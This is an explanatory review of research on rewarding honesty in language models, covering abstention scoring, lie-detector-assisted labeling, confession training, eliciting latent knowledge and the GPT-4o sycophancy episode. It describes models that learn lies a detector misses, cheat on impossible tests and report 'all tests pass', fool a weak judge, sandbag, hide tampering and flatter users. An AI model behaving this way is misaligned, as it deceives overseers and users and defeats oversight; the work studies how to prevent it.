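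The probe still scored a random derivable puzzle higher than a random underivable one 92 to 99 percent of the time. So the collapsed models still represented the information needed for an honest answer.

But the scores of the underivable puzzles had risen so much that the probe, at its original cutoff, classified 55 to 98 percent of them as derivable. A developer using the probe to detect false claims would have missed most of them.

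The rise in the scores also makes it harder to say what the models believed. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 99 percent of underivable puzzles honestly, so a probe fitted then could hardly distinguish "this goal is derivable" from "I am about to say derivable". If training only made the model more inclined to say "derivable" about everything, the scores would rise together and keep their order, which fits the results. The probe is strong evidence that the models still distinguished derivable goals from underivable ones, but weaker evidence that they believed the opposite of what they answered.

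### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

When a model says it doesn't know the answer to a factual question, that claim can be hard to check. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. When a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", a model with any chance of being right does better on average by guessing.

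They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has chance p of being right and a wrong answer costs λ, the expected score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

This is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ), which equals t. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent target, but its formula gives 3.)

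The threshold goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that if declining has a loss of c and a mistake has a loss of 1, the classifier should answer only when its most likely label has a probability above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, for example, it needs more than 80 percent confidence. In the scoring above, c corresponds to 1/(1 + λ), so c = 0.2 matches a penalty of 4.

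The margin for the honest choice grows as the model's confidence moves further from the threshold. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 by answering, and one that is 60 percent sure gains 0.6 by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe an equivalent version that gives 0.75 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. The threshold stays at 75 percent, but every margin is a quarter as large, so a reward model error of the same size would do more harm.

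### How false positives encourage guessing

Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, which, as Kalai and colleagues note, may sometimes mark a wrong guess as right. With random errors and a false positive rate of e₀, an answer with chance p of being right passes with probability e₀ + Jp. Guessing pays when that probability is above t, so when

p > (t − e₀)/J.

With a penalty of 3, a false positive rate of 20 percent and no false negatives, the confidence above which guessing has a positive expected reward falls from 75 percent to (0.75 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 69 percent. A model that is 70 percent sure would lose 0.2 on average by guessing under a perfect grader, but gains 0.04 under this one. The table gives this threshold for other error rates.

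| Wrong answers accepted | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 10% | 44% | 72% | 89% |
| 20% | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

False negatives, by contrast, raise the threshold. If the grader in the example also rejects 10 percent of right answers, guessing raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above about 79 percent.

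If the errors are random and the developer knows their rates, changing the penalty can restore the intended confidence threshold. If the grader accepts 20 percent of wrong answers, for example, raising the penalty from 3 to 4 moves the threshold back to 75 percent. A single penalty can't correct errors that depend on the kind of answer. If the grader accepts half of the wrong answers that include a precise date but only 10 percent of vague ones, a penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent confidence for precise answers and above 72 percent for vague ones.

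### Training can silence a model that knows the answer

Chow's rule describes the best choice on each question, but training may not teach a model to make it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school math problems, using a perfect answer key. The model received 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every reward has no effect on GRPO training and turns this setup into their earlier comparison, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The guaranteed reward here is for saying "I don't know", so collapse means the model gives that response to every question.

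The model's answers were right 70 percent of the time before training, so the break-even penalty was 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. With lower penalties, it abstained on at most 3 percent of new problems. With a penalty of 2.9, it still answered 94 percent, because practice raised its accuracy above the 75 percent it needed to break even. With a penalty of 9.4, in two runs the model ended up abstaining on at least 99 percent of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

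That last result departs from Chow's rule, which would have the model answer the problems it reliably solves. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. With the penalty of 9.4, answering everything earns about −2.1 per problem, while abstaining earns 0. If the model has learned a general tendency to answer, training weakens that tendency, and the model answers fewer easy problems as well as fewer hard ones. The average reward rises toward zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

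The usual KL penalty doesn't get the model to start answering again. The penalty and the reward both change the model in proportion to h(1 − h), where h is now the chance of answering. When the model answers 1 percent of the time, this factor is 25 times smaller than when it answers half the time, so both effects weaken together. In Che and colleagues' experiments, within ten training steps, models stopped answering questions they could still solve. The researchers later saw a model with 7 billion parameters begin to answer again, but they ran that experiment only once.

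Dividing by the spread of rewards causes a further problem when answers are rare. If a group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions, the answer's advantage is about 2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Even if the developer set a penalty of 9, the effective penalty is 1, so training favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. With 20 percent false positives, that threshold drops to 38 percent.

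Che and colleagues recommend taking abstention out of training. The model always answers and states its confidence, and is rewarded for both, as in RLCR. The developer withholds low-confidence answers only when people use the model. As with RLCR, grading errors would shift the stated confidence. With 20 percent false positives, the model would state 80 percent confidence in an answer that is right 75 percent of the time, so a developer who wants to withhold answers less than 75 percent likely to be right would need to set the cutoff at 80 percent.

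## Preference labels assisted by a lie detector

Developers often train language models on preferences. A labeler picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like it more common. A labeler who doesn't notice a lie may prefer it to an unwelcome truth, but it costs too much to have every answer checked by experts who would notice. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested having experts check only the answers that a lie detector flags as suspicious.

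The detector is a linear probe on the model's internal activations. It affects only the labels, so training never rewards or penalizes the model directly for its detector score.

### When honesty should win

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each prompt gives an AI assistant a role and some facts, usually including an awkward one, then a user's question. In one example, the prompt describes a fault that led an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with the app's recommendations. Each example has a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the prompt. Because the prompt gives the model the facts, the dataset comes closer to measuring honesty than a general knowledge test does, although Cundy and Gleave didn't measure the model's beliefs separately.

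They used 5 percent of the examples to build the detector, 5 percent for the final evaluation and the rest for training. A formula took the place of human labelers. It gave a truthful answer a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, and picked the truth over the lie with probability

e^(R_truth)/(e^(R_truth) + e^(R_lie)).

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth in 73 percent of comparisons, and a detected lie does so in 12 percent. (The paper's text gives 5 percent for a detected lie, which is the figure for a reward gap of 3, not 2. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from the research organization FAR.AI, has the truth winning 88 percent of the time, which matches the payoffs.)

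Suppose the detector catches every lie with the same probability t, however the model tells it. The average reward for lying is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

so honesty has a margin of 1 − (2 − 3t) = 3t − 1. This is positive when the detector catches more than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 70 percent, the margin is 1.1.

The break-even point is slightly higher if we count labels instead of rewards. The share of comparisons that lies win is 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t, which falls below half when t is above about 38 percent.

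### What the training runs found

Cundy and Gleave mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They compared two training methods. With GRPO, the model writes its own answers, and a reward model fitted to the labels scores them. With direct preference optimization (DPO), an off-policy method, the model learns only from the pairs of answers already in the dataset. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, agreeing with human judges 91 percent of the time.

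The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. The margins and label shares come from the formulas above.

| Method | Lies caught during labeling | Margin over the average lie | Labels favoring the lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.71 | 38% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 1.85 | 15% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 1.46 | 23% | 15% |

The first model lied in nearly every answer even though honesty earned a comfortably higher reward than the average lie. With GRPO, models were mostly deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70 to 75 percent of lies, and mostly honest at high detection rates. That threshold is roughly twice the predicted break-even rate. The original Llama model lied in 22 percent of its answers, so the best runs made it more honest than it was before training.

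DPO kept deception under 25 percent at realistic detection rates, and *Avoiding AI Deception* reports 65 percent as the highest rate in any DPO run. The deception rate also rose gradually as detection got worse, without the sudden jump that GRPO showed. Cundy and Gleave note that this is close to what we would expect from a model that lied as often as the labels favored lies.

### The average lie and the best lie

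The break-even calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to be caught. Suppose instead that nine-tenths of the lies in the dataset are of a kind the detector catches 80 percent of the time, and the rest are of a kind it never catches. The overall detection rate is then 72 percent, and honesty's margin over the average lie is 1.16. But a lie of the second kind always earns 2, so honesty's margin over it is −1. Any kind of lie that the detector catches less than a third of the time earns more, on average, than the truth.

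GRPO samples many answers and promotes those that score best, so it can find lies that the detector misses. After GRPO training, the models that still lied almost always did so without triggering the detector used for their labels. The detector's misses followed a pattern, like the errors of the graders that accepted an unsuitable method. DPO uses only the lies already in the dataset, so the average matters more. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a single pair of answers per question makes it hard for the model to learn which features of a lie were rewarded.

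This doesn't explain why GRPO produced honest models at high detection rates. Even if the detector caught 95 percent of lies, the best lie would still have a reward of 2. But GRPO's rewards came from the reward model, which had to learn from its 58,500 training pairs that some lies are preferable to the truth. About 25,000 of those pairs contained an undetected lie at a detection rate of 57 percent, but only about 2,900 did at 95 percent.

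To see how much the reward model could learn, Cundy and Gleave trained a second version directly on the payoffs. It identified about 70 percent of undetected lies when the detector caught around 60 percent of all lies, 35 percent when it caught 88 percent, and almost none when it caught nearly all. Models trained with this more accurate reward model generally lied more at the same detection rate. So part of the honesty at high detection rates came from the reward model's failure to learn what the labelers preferred.

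Random expert checks would make the equal-detection assumption true, because a model can't affect which answers the expert sees. Cundy and Gleave compare the two approaches on paper. With a detector that catches 80 percent of lies, their method needs about 54,600 expert labels for 120,000 answers. If the experts checked that many answers at random, they would catch 45.5 percent of lies of every kind, and honesty would have a margin of 0.37 over all of them. The detector gives a margin of 1.4 over the average lie but −1 over a lie it can't detect. (The paper puts the average reward for lying under random checks at −0.29, but its formula gives 0.64. Honesty wins either way.)

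Random checks become less attractive when lies are rare. If a tenth of the answers are lies and the developer builds a cheaper detector from 300 of them, the method needs 18,000 expert labels. The same number of random checks would catch only 15 percent of lies and give honesty a margin of −0.55.

### What a KL penalty adds

A KL penalty can keep a model honest even when lying earns more reward, if the reference model is honest enough. We can calculate how honest it must be from the earlier formula for the trained model's odds. Let π₀ be the reference model's probability of giving an answer and π the trained model's.

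At the optimum, moving a little probability from a lie to an honest answer can't raise the average reward after the penalty. The two answers must therefore have the same reward after the penalty:

R(honest) − β ln(π(honest)/π₀(honest)) = R(lie) − β ln(π(lie)/π₀(lie)).

Rearranging gives

π(honest)/π(lie) = π₀(honest)/π₀(lie) × e^((R(honest) − R(lie))/β).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for any two outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short proof of the underlying result.

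An undetected lie earns a reward 1 higher than the truth. With β = 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's default, the exponential is e^(−10), or about 1/22,000. The reference model would need to favor the honest answer over undetected lies by about 22,000 to 1 for the trained model to give each equally often. The table gives the odds needed at other values of β.

| β | Reference odds for equal shares of honesty and lies | Reference odds for 10 percent lies |
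|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 to 1 | 67 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 150 to 1 | 1,300 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 to 1 | 200,000 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 490 million to 1 | 4.4 billion to 1 |

Very rare lies might still not become dominant, because training can reinforce a lie only after sampling it. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs lasted 150,000 episodes. If each episode produced one answer, a lie with initial odds of 1 in 22,000 would appear about seven times in a run if those odds stayed the same.

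The experiments confirmed that β matters a great deal. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that at a detection rate of about 68 percent, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut deception from a peak of 95 percent to as little as 25 percent. At the default β of 0.1, models with similar detection rates lied more than 85 percent of the time. These results roughly fit the formula if the reward gap against honesty was about 0.4 and the reference model favored honesty by about 7 to 1. A gap smaller than 1 is plausible because the reward model had only partly learned to prefer undetected lies. But this is only a rough check, because two fitted numbers can match almost any two results.

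The formula also helps explain a result that puzzled Cundy and Gleave. With the more accurate reward model, deception jumped from about 25 to 90 percent when the detection rate fell from 88 to 70 percent, while the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognized rose only from 35 to 55 percent. They doubted this increase could explain the whole jump. But the jump multiplies the odds of lying by 27, which requires a change in the reward gap of only 0.33 when β = 0.1.

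At a detection rate of about 91 percent, β had much less effect on GRPO and no significant effect on DPO. In the GRPO runs, the reward model had probably learned little about undetected lies, so the penalty had little to counteract.

The formula doesn't describe every version of GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the standard version converges to different odds because it divides the rewards by their spread but not the penalty. With two possible answers and large groups, the final odds depend on β and on which answer has the higher reward, but not on the size of the difference. Cundy and Gleave subtracted the penalty from the reward before comparing answers, so the exponential formula should describe their runs better.

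Many developers now use much smaller penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward gap of just 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of about 10⁴³, which is too large for the honesty of any realistic reference model to offset.

### Recommendations and limits

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a lie detector in labeling only if it catches more than 90 percent of lies on the relevant kind of data. They also recommend off-policy training, a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted and honest reference model, and separate monitoring with a detector not used in the labeling.

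None of these measures makes honesty more rewarding than the best undetected lie. Off-policy training and a strong penalty make it harder for the model to reach that lie, and a high detection rate makes it harder for the reward model to learn that labelers prefer it. These protections have drawbacks, since DPO usually performs somewhat worse than methods like GRPO, and a strong penalty limits what else the model can learn.

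The experiments used one dataset, DolusChat, with simulated labelers and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The detector's training examples came from the same source as the answers it had to judge, which a developer can't count on. DolusChat doesn't measure how useful honest answers are, so the experiments don't show whether the honest models gave useful answers. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with model size. They expected larger models to have opposing effects, because detectors would improve but reward models would also learn more from a few undetected lies.

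In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They kept the same payoffs but adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15 so they could compare models of different sizes. When the detector caught 99 percent of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34 percent for the smallest Llama model to 14 percent for the largest. They ran few experiments at the largest size.

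They also measured how often the reward model scored a random undetected lie above a random honest answer. This shows whether the reward favors undetected lies or honest answers, though not by how much, and a developer can calculate it before training a model on that reward. Reward models that preferred undetected lies more often tended to produce more deceptive models, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.94. At detection rates of 80 percent or less, larger reward models had a stronger preference for these lies, as Cundy and Gleave had feared.

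The larger models still lied less, apparently because their reference models also lied less. In most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' comparisons, the reference model's rate of undetected lying predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference did. This fits the KL formula, where the result depends on both the reference odds and the reward gap, but the analysis can't rule out other causes that vary with model size.

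False alarms were the main practical problem. At a detection rate of 90 percent, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3 percent of honest Llama answers and 1.9 percent of honest Qwen answers. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 4 to 14 percent for Llama and 43 to 67 percent for Qwen. An expert who reviews the flagged answers can correct these mistakes, so false alarms cost money but don't reduce the honesty margin.

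A cheaper variant skips the expert and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1. If the detector flags a share f of honest answers, honest answers earn 1 − 2f on average, and their margin over the average lie is 3t − 2f − 1. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.67, that margin is 0.36, compared with 1.7 when the expert corrects the false alarms. Cundy and Gleave saw deception rise again in this variant at detection rates above 90 percent, where false alarms became common. One unusually deceptive model may account for much of that rise. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such harm, even in a test where the detector flagged about half of the honest answers.

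## Rewarding a model for admitting its own faults

A lie detector looks for dishonesty from outside the model. A developer can also ask the model what it did wrong and reward it for an honest reply. Models often don't volunteer this information. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks that were impossible because a test contradicted the rest of the task. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. The other three models cheated in 264 of 360 attempts, and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those 264, or 27 percent. If a model cheats and then reports that "all tests pass," the report may be literally true, but it misleads the user by leaving out how the model got them to pass. Models also hide their faults outside artificial tests. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model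 incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

### A second output with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report such faults. After the model has answered a user, a message from the developer asks it for a confession about that answer. The confession has three parts:

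- a list of the stated and implied instructions that the answer should have followed,
- an analysis of whether the answer followed each one, and
- a list of any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

A separate reward model, or judge, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn a second reward by admitting it. If admitting the cheating took away the first reward, the model would have an incentive to deny it.

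The judge doesn't need an answer key, so OpenAI can add confessions to almost any training task. It tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

### When admitting a fault pays

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might cheat on a task but confess honestly. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling the reward model. The trick then earns 0.4 more on average. Now suppose a false denial in the confession also fools the judge half the time. An honest admission still earns more if the judge can verify it more than half the time.

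If the judge accepts an honest admission with probability c and the best false denial with probability a, the honesty margin is c − a. With c = 0.9 and a = 0.5, the margin is 0.4. A judge that is easy to fool can therefore still reward honesty, as long as it accepts honest admissions more often than the best false denials.

Barak and colleagues expect c to be high because an admission is easier to check than a denial. A model that wrote the expected test results into its program can point to the line, and the judge need only check that line. To refute a denial, the judge may have to search the whole answer for faults. The code reviewers in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments faced a similar asymmetry, but they had to find the bug first, whereas a model that cheated deliberately does not have to search for its fault. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess when they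 had broken an instruction through confusion.

A model gains less from confessing when it isn't sure whether it broke an instruction. Suppose the judge accepts 90 percent of true admissions and true denials, 50 percent of false denials and 10 percent of false admissions. If the model thinks it failed with probability u, its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8u for admitting the failure and 0.9 − 0.4u for denying it. Admitting earns a higher expected reward only when u is above two-thirds, so a model that is 60 percent sure it failed is better off denying it. The confession's third part can help by letting the model state its doubt instead.

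### A judge that couldn't count

OpenAI tested the idea by deliberately training a model against a weak judge. The writing tasks set a word count for each sentence, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length. The weak judge's scores rose, while the answers' accuracy, as measured by a stronger evaluator, fell.

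The confessions became more accurate during training, even though the same weak judge scored them. By the end, the model admitted nearly every failure to follow the word counts.

The judge's general ability was the same for both outputs, so it can't explain the difference. Barak and colleagues' explanation is that even a judge that is bad at counting can verify a failure once the confession points it out. The confessions were also accurate when the answer did follow the instructions. This counts against the possibility that the model, which failed often, raised its confession score by admitting failure every time. OpenAI didn't repeat this experiment without the confession reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from that reward.

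### What confession training changed

On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the trained model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This average includes cases where the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. For example, if it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations.

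Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer version of the training. A second judge, told which misbehavior to look for, checked whether each confession admitted it, expressed uncertainty about it, denied it or left it out. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference because most confessions were already correct. When it had misbehaved, its confessions after training more often reported a failed objective and less often expressed uncertainty.

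The improvement may be in thoroughness rather than honesty. The tests encouraged the model to misbehave, but not necessarily to lie about it afterward. OpenAI also found no deliberate omissions among the wrong confessions it examined, before or after training. A more direct test of the honesty margin would start with a model that gives dishonest confessions.

Results appeared to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The prompt warns the model that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50 percent. Barak and colleagues read the apparent failures and found that most were borderline. In these cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50 percent.

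A reader commenting on Barak and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong argued that this result deserved closer study. Other experiments had shown that the threat to deployment does affect such a model's answers, even when its written reasoning gives more innocent explanations. Barak and colleagues replied that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it, and that they would study the problem further before deploying the method. The margin condition may explain this difference. A judge can often check that an answer is wrong but can't see the motive, so a model may lose little or no reward by leaving the motive out.

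### When the judge misunderstands an admission

A model could also confess to a minor fault and hide a serious one. Another reader gave an example in which a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing if the model says nothing, but a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as inaccurate if the model explains what it did.

Suppose an accepted confession earns a reward of 1. The judge accepts an honest confession 95 percent of the time and a false denial 99.9 percent of the time, so disclosing the tampering earns 0.95 on average and hiding it earns 0.999, which is 0.049 more. The threshold of one half for verifying honest confessions applies only when a false denial works half the time. Here, the judge would have to verify honest confessions more than 99.9 percent of the time for disclosure to earn more.

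The reader suggested a bonus based on the most serious fault that the model accurately admits. Suppose the judge pays a bonus of B, on top of the normal reward of 1, whenever it accepts an admission of tampering. If it understands such an admission with probability c, disclosure earns more than concealment when

c(1 + B) > 0.999, or B > 0.999/c − 1.

With c = 0.95, a bonus of about 0.052 (just over 5 percent of the normal reward) is enough. The table shows how the required bonus grows as the tampering becomes harder to explain.

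| Chance that the judge understands | Honesty margin without a bonus | Bonus needed to break even | Bonus needed for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 20% | −0.80 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 5% | −0.95 | 19 | 21 |

The reader thought a bonus would probably work if the judge had more than a 20 percent chance of understanding. That should cover most blatant cheating, but perhaps not sandbagging on tasks where quality is hard to judge.

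A bonus also gives an innocent model an incentive to invent faults. If the judge accepts invented tampering with probability f, a false admission earns f(1 + B), while an honest confession earns about 1. With a bonus of 4, inventing tampering earns more if the judge accepts over 20 percent of false admissions. Comparing this with the break-even formula shows that some bonus can make honesty earn more whether or not the model tampered, if the judge accepts real admissions more often than invented ones, but that no bonus can if it accepts both equally often.

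### Better judges and heavier penalties

Barak and colleagues replied that they were exploring ways to give the judge more computing time than the model has. They were also adding a heavy penalty for any confession that omits tampering or a judgment call.

In the reader's example, a penalty alone would have to be more than 49 times the normal reward, because the judge would impose it on only one concealment in a thousand. If extra computing time raised the detection rate to 1 percent, a penalty of just over 4 times the normal reward would be enough. At detection rates above 5 percent, honesty would earn more reward on average without any penalty. More computing time might also help the judge understand honest explanations, which would lower these figures further.

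However, a large penalty can also fall on honest models, as with the students who were unlucky in a retest. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of honest confessions as incomplete, honest and dishonest models would face the same expected penalty, and making the penalty larger would not increase the honesty margin.

Barak and colleagues' third reply was that a model can't predict the judge perfectly, so admitting a fault may be safer than trying to hide it. Suppose the judge always catches a tenth of concealments and never catches the rest. A model that can't predict which ones will be caught earns 0.9 on average by concealing and 0.95 by confessing. But a model that can predict this does better by hiding the nine-tenths that the judge misses, just as a model can learn to tell the lies that a detector misses. Barak and colleagues accept that a model able to predict the judge perfectly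 might learn to do this.

Another participant suggested creating training tasks with subtle opportunities to cheat. The developer would know about each opportunity in advance, so the judge could reward admissions of faults that it would otherwise miss. This could make honesty the better-rewarded choice on those tasks, but the model would still have to admit its faults on tasks without planted opportunities. It might also learn to recognize the planted opportunities.

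### Saying what the evaluator would believe

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including things its developer can't check. They called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains their distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. *ELK prize results* describes a competition for solutions, which received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. It groups the main proposals by their counterexamples.

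In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator may not be a person. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether programs are correct. Developers then want it to judge programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot.

Suppose there are 100 training programs, and an honest model always gives the right verdict on whether a program is correct. In training, the model gets a point each time its verdict matches the engineer's label.

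| The engineer's mistakes | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 5 at random | 95 | 95 |
| 5, all on a recognizable kind of subtle bug | 95 | 100 |

When mistakes are random, the simulator can't predict which labels will be wrong, so it does best by giving the correct verdict. The mistakes in the last row follow a bias that the simulator can learn, and matching them earns it five more points. The honest model never scores higher than the simulator, so the honesty margin is zero at best. Multiplying the rewards or adding more labels of the same quality can't make the margin positive.

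A perfect score during training therefore doesn't show which kind of model the developer has. The two models give the same answers except on programs that the engineer would misjudge.

One reader in the LessWrong discussion argued that developers could make simulation harder by varying the training situations and keeping the model from knowing exactly how people will evaluate it. In the code example, the simulator benefits from giving a wrong verdict only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the engineer will make that mistake. If it is never that sure, it gives the same answers as the honest model. So less predictable evaluation can remove the simulator's advantage in training, but it doesn't give the honest model one.

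### What the impossibility theorems assume

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem. They represent the model's environment as a causal diagram of how the facts, the model's answer and its reward affect one another. An honest answer is the one the model considers most probable. A "robustly capable" agent chooses the best actions for its goal however conditions change.

The first theorem covers an evaluator whose mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn. In that case, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, not an honest agent.

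In the second case, the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Training may still produce a simulator if the training method doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce a simulator, or how likely this is.

Several assumptions simplify the problem. Each question asks for the value of one variable, and the developer and agent agree on what the variables are. The agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. The evaluator gives its best guess from a correct model of the world, an assumption Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic. The first theorem covers only environments in which the best answer depends on conditions and the answer affects nothing except the reward, and it holds for almost all of them.

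The assumption that training has no bias toward either kind of model matters most for confessions. In practice, training starts from a particular model, which may already be closer to honesty or to simulation. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that language models may already contain an honest persona, which training could strengthen even if some rewards were wrong. Another replied that early training consists largely of predicting what people would write, and that later training rarely requires a model to tell the truth about its own internal activity. If the two kinds of model earn equal rewards, the starting model's tendencies could determine which kind training produces.

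The theorems also show why a reward for behavior affects beliefs only indirectly. A developer sees a model's answer but usually can't see its belief, so two models that give the same answers receive the same rewards, even if only one is reporting what it believes. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. Rewarding such an agent for true answers therefore rewards honesty, but the evaluator has to know which answers are true.

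Friedl and colleagues point out another difference from scoring rules. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster for an honest report when the report is made, whereas a developer wants a model to remain honest after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded. The honesty margin during training can't guarantee this by itself, so they suggest studying whether feedback based on a model's internal workings could help.

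### Does honesty carry over?

Later experiments give some reason for optimism, at least with present models. Li et al. (*Spilling the Beans*, 2026) trained models to admit false answers to simple factual questions, then asked them about hidden objectives. In each training conversation, the model first gives either a true or a false answer to a question it can answer correctly. It is then asked whether it told the truth, and the training example supplies an honest reply. The model learns by imitating these examples, so no judge's reward is involved.

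Questioning the trained models identified hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of detections that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The original models lied under the same questioning, and the score was 0. The trained models also revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details of their objectives. A model that had only learned to say what an uninformed questioner would believe should have denied having a hidden objective. This result therefore suggests that honesty about one subject can carry over to another.

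But Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that this training also makes models give more wrong answers to questions like those in the training examples. Half of those examples begin with a lie, so the model may be learning to lie as well as to confess.

A small replication of OpenAI's word-count experiment trained Qwen3-8B, using a program that counted the words to check the model's confessions. The confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, even under prompts warning that failed answers would count against the model. But when a prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it confessed to only about 3 percent of its failures. In a separate test, making models without confession training number every word before confessing removed most of their false claims, so they had probably failed to check their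 work rather than chosen to lie about it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a different way to encourage honesty beyond what the evaluator can check. During training, the model learns to respond to evaluators of varying quality and is told how good each one is. In deployment, the developer asks it to respond as if to an ideal evaluator. This might draw out knowledge that a weaker evaluator couldn't reward, but only if the model extends the pattern correctly to an evaluator it never had in training.

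## Reward models that prefer agreeable or confident answers

The people who rate a chatbot's answers are often its users, and some would rather hear that they are right. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by accepting a false claim or praising a bad plan. If the agreeable answer gets a higher reward than the honest one on some prompts, the honesty margin is negative on those prompts, even if honest answers get higher rewards on average.

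### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several separately weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The sycophantic update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

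OpenAI didn't publish the weights, so suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 0.3 above a flattering answer, while users' ratings score it 0.5 below. If the ratings get a share w of the total weight, the honesty margin is

0.3(1 − w) − 0.5w = 0.3 − 0.8w.

The margin is 0.14 when the ratings get 20 percent of the weight and −0.02 when they get 40 percent. On a prompt where the primary signal favors honesty by only 0.1, the margin is −0.02 at 20 percent. A new signal can therefore reverse the margin on some prompts even when honesty still earns more reward on most prompts.

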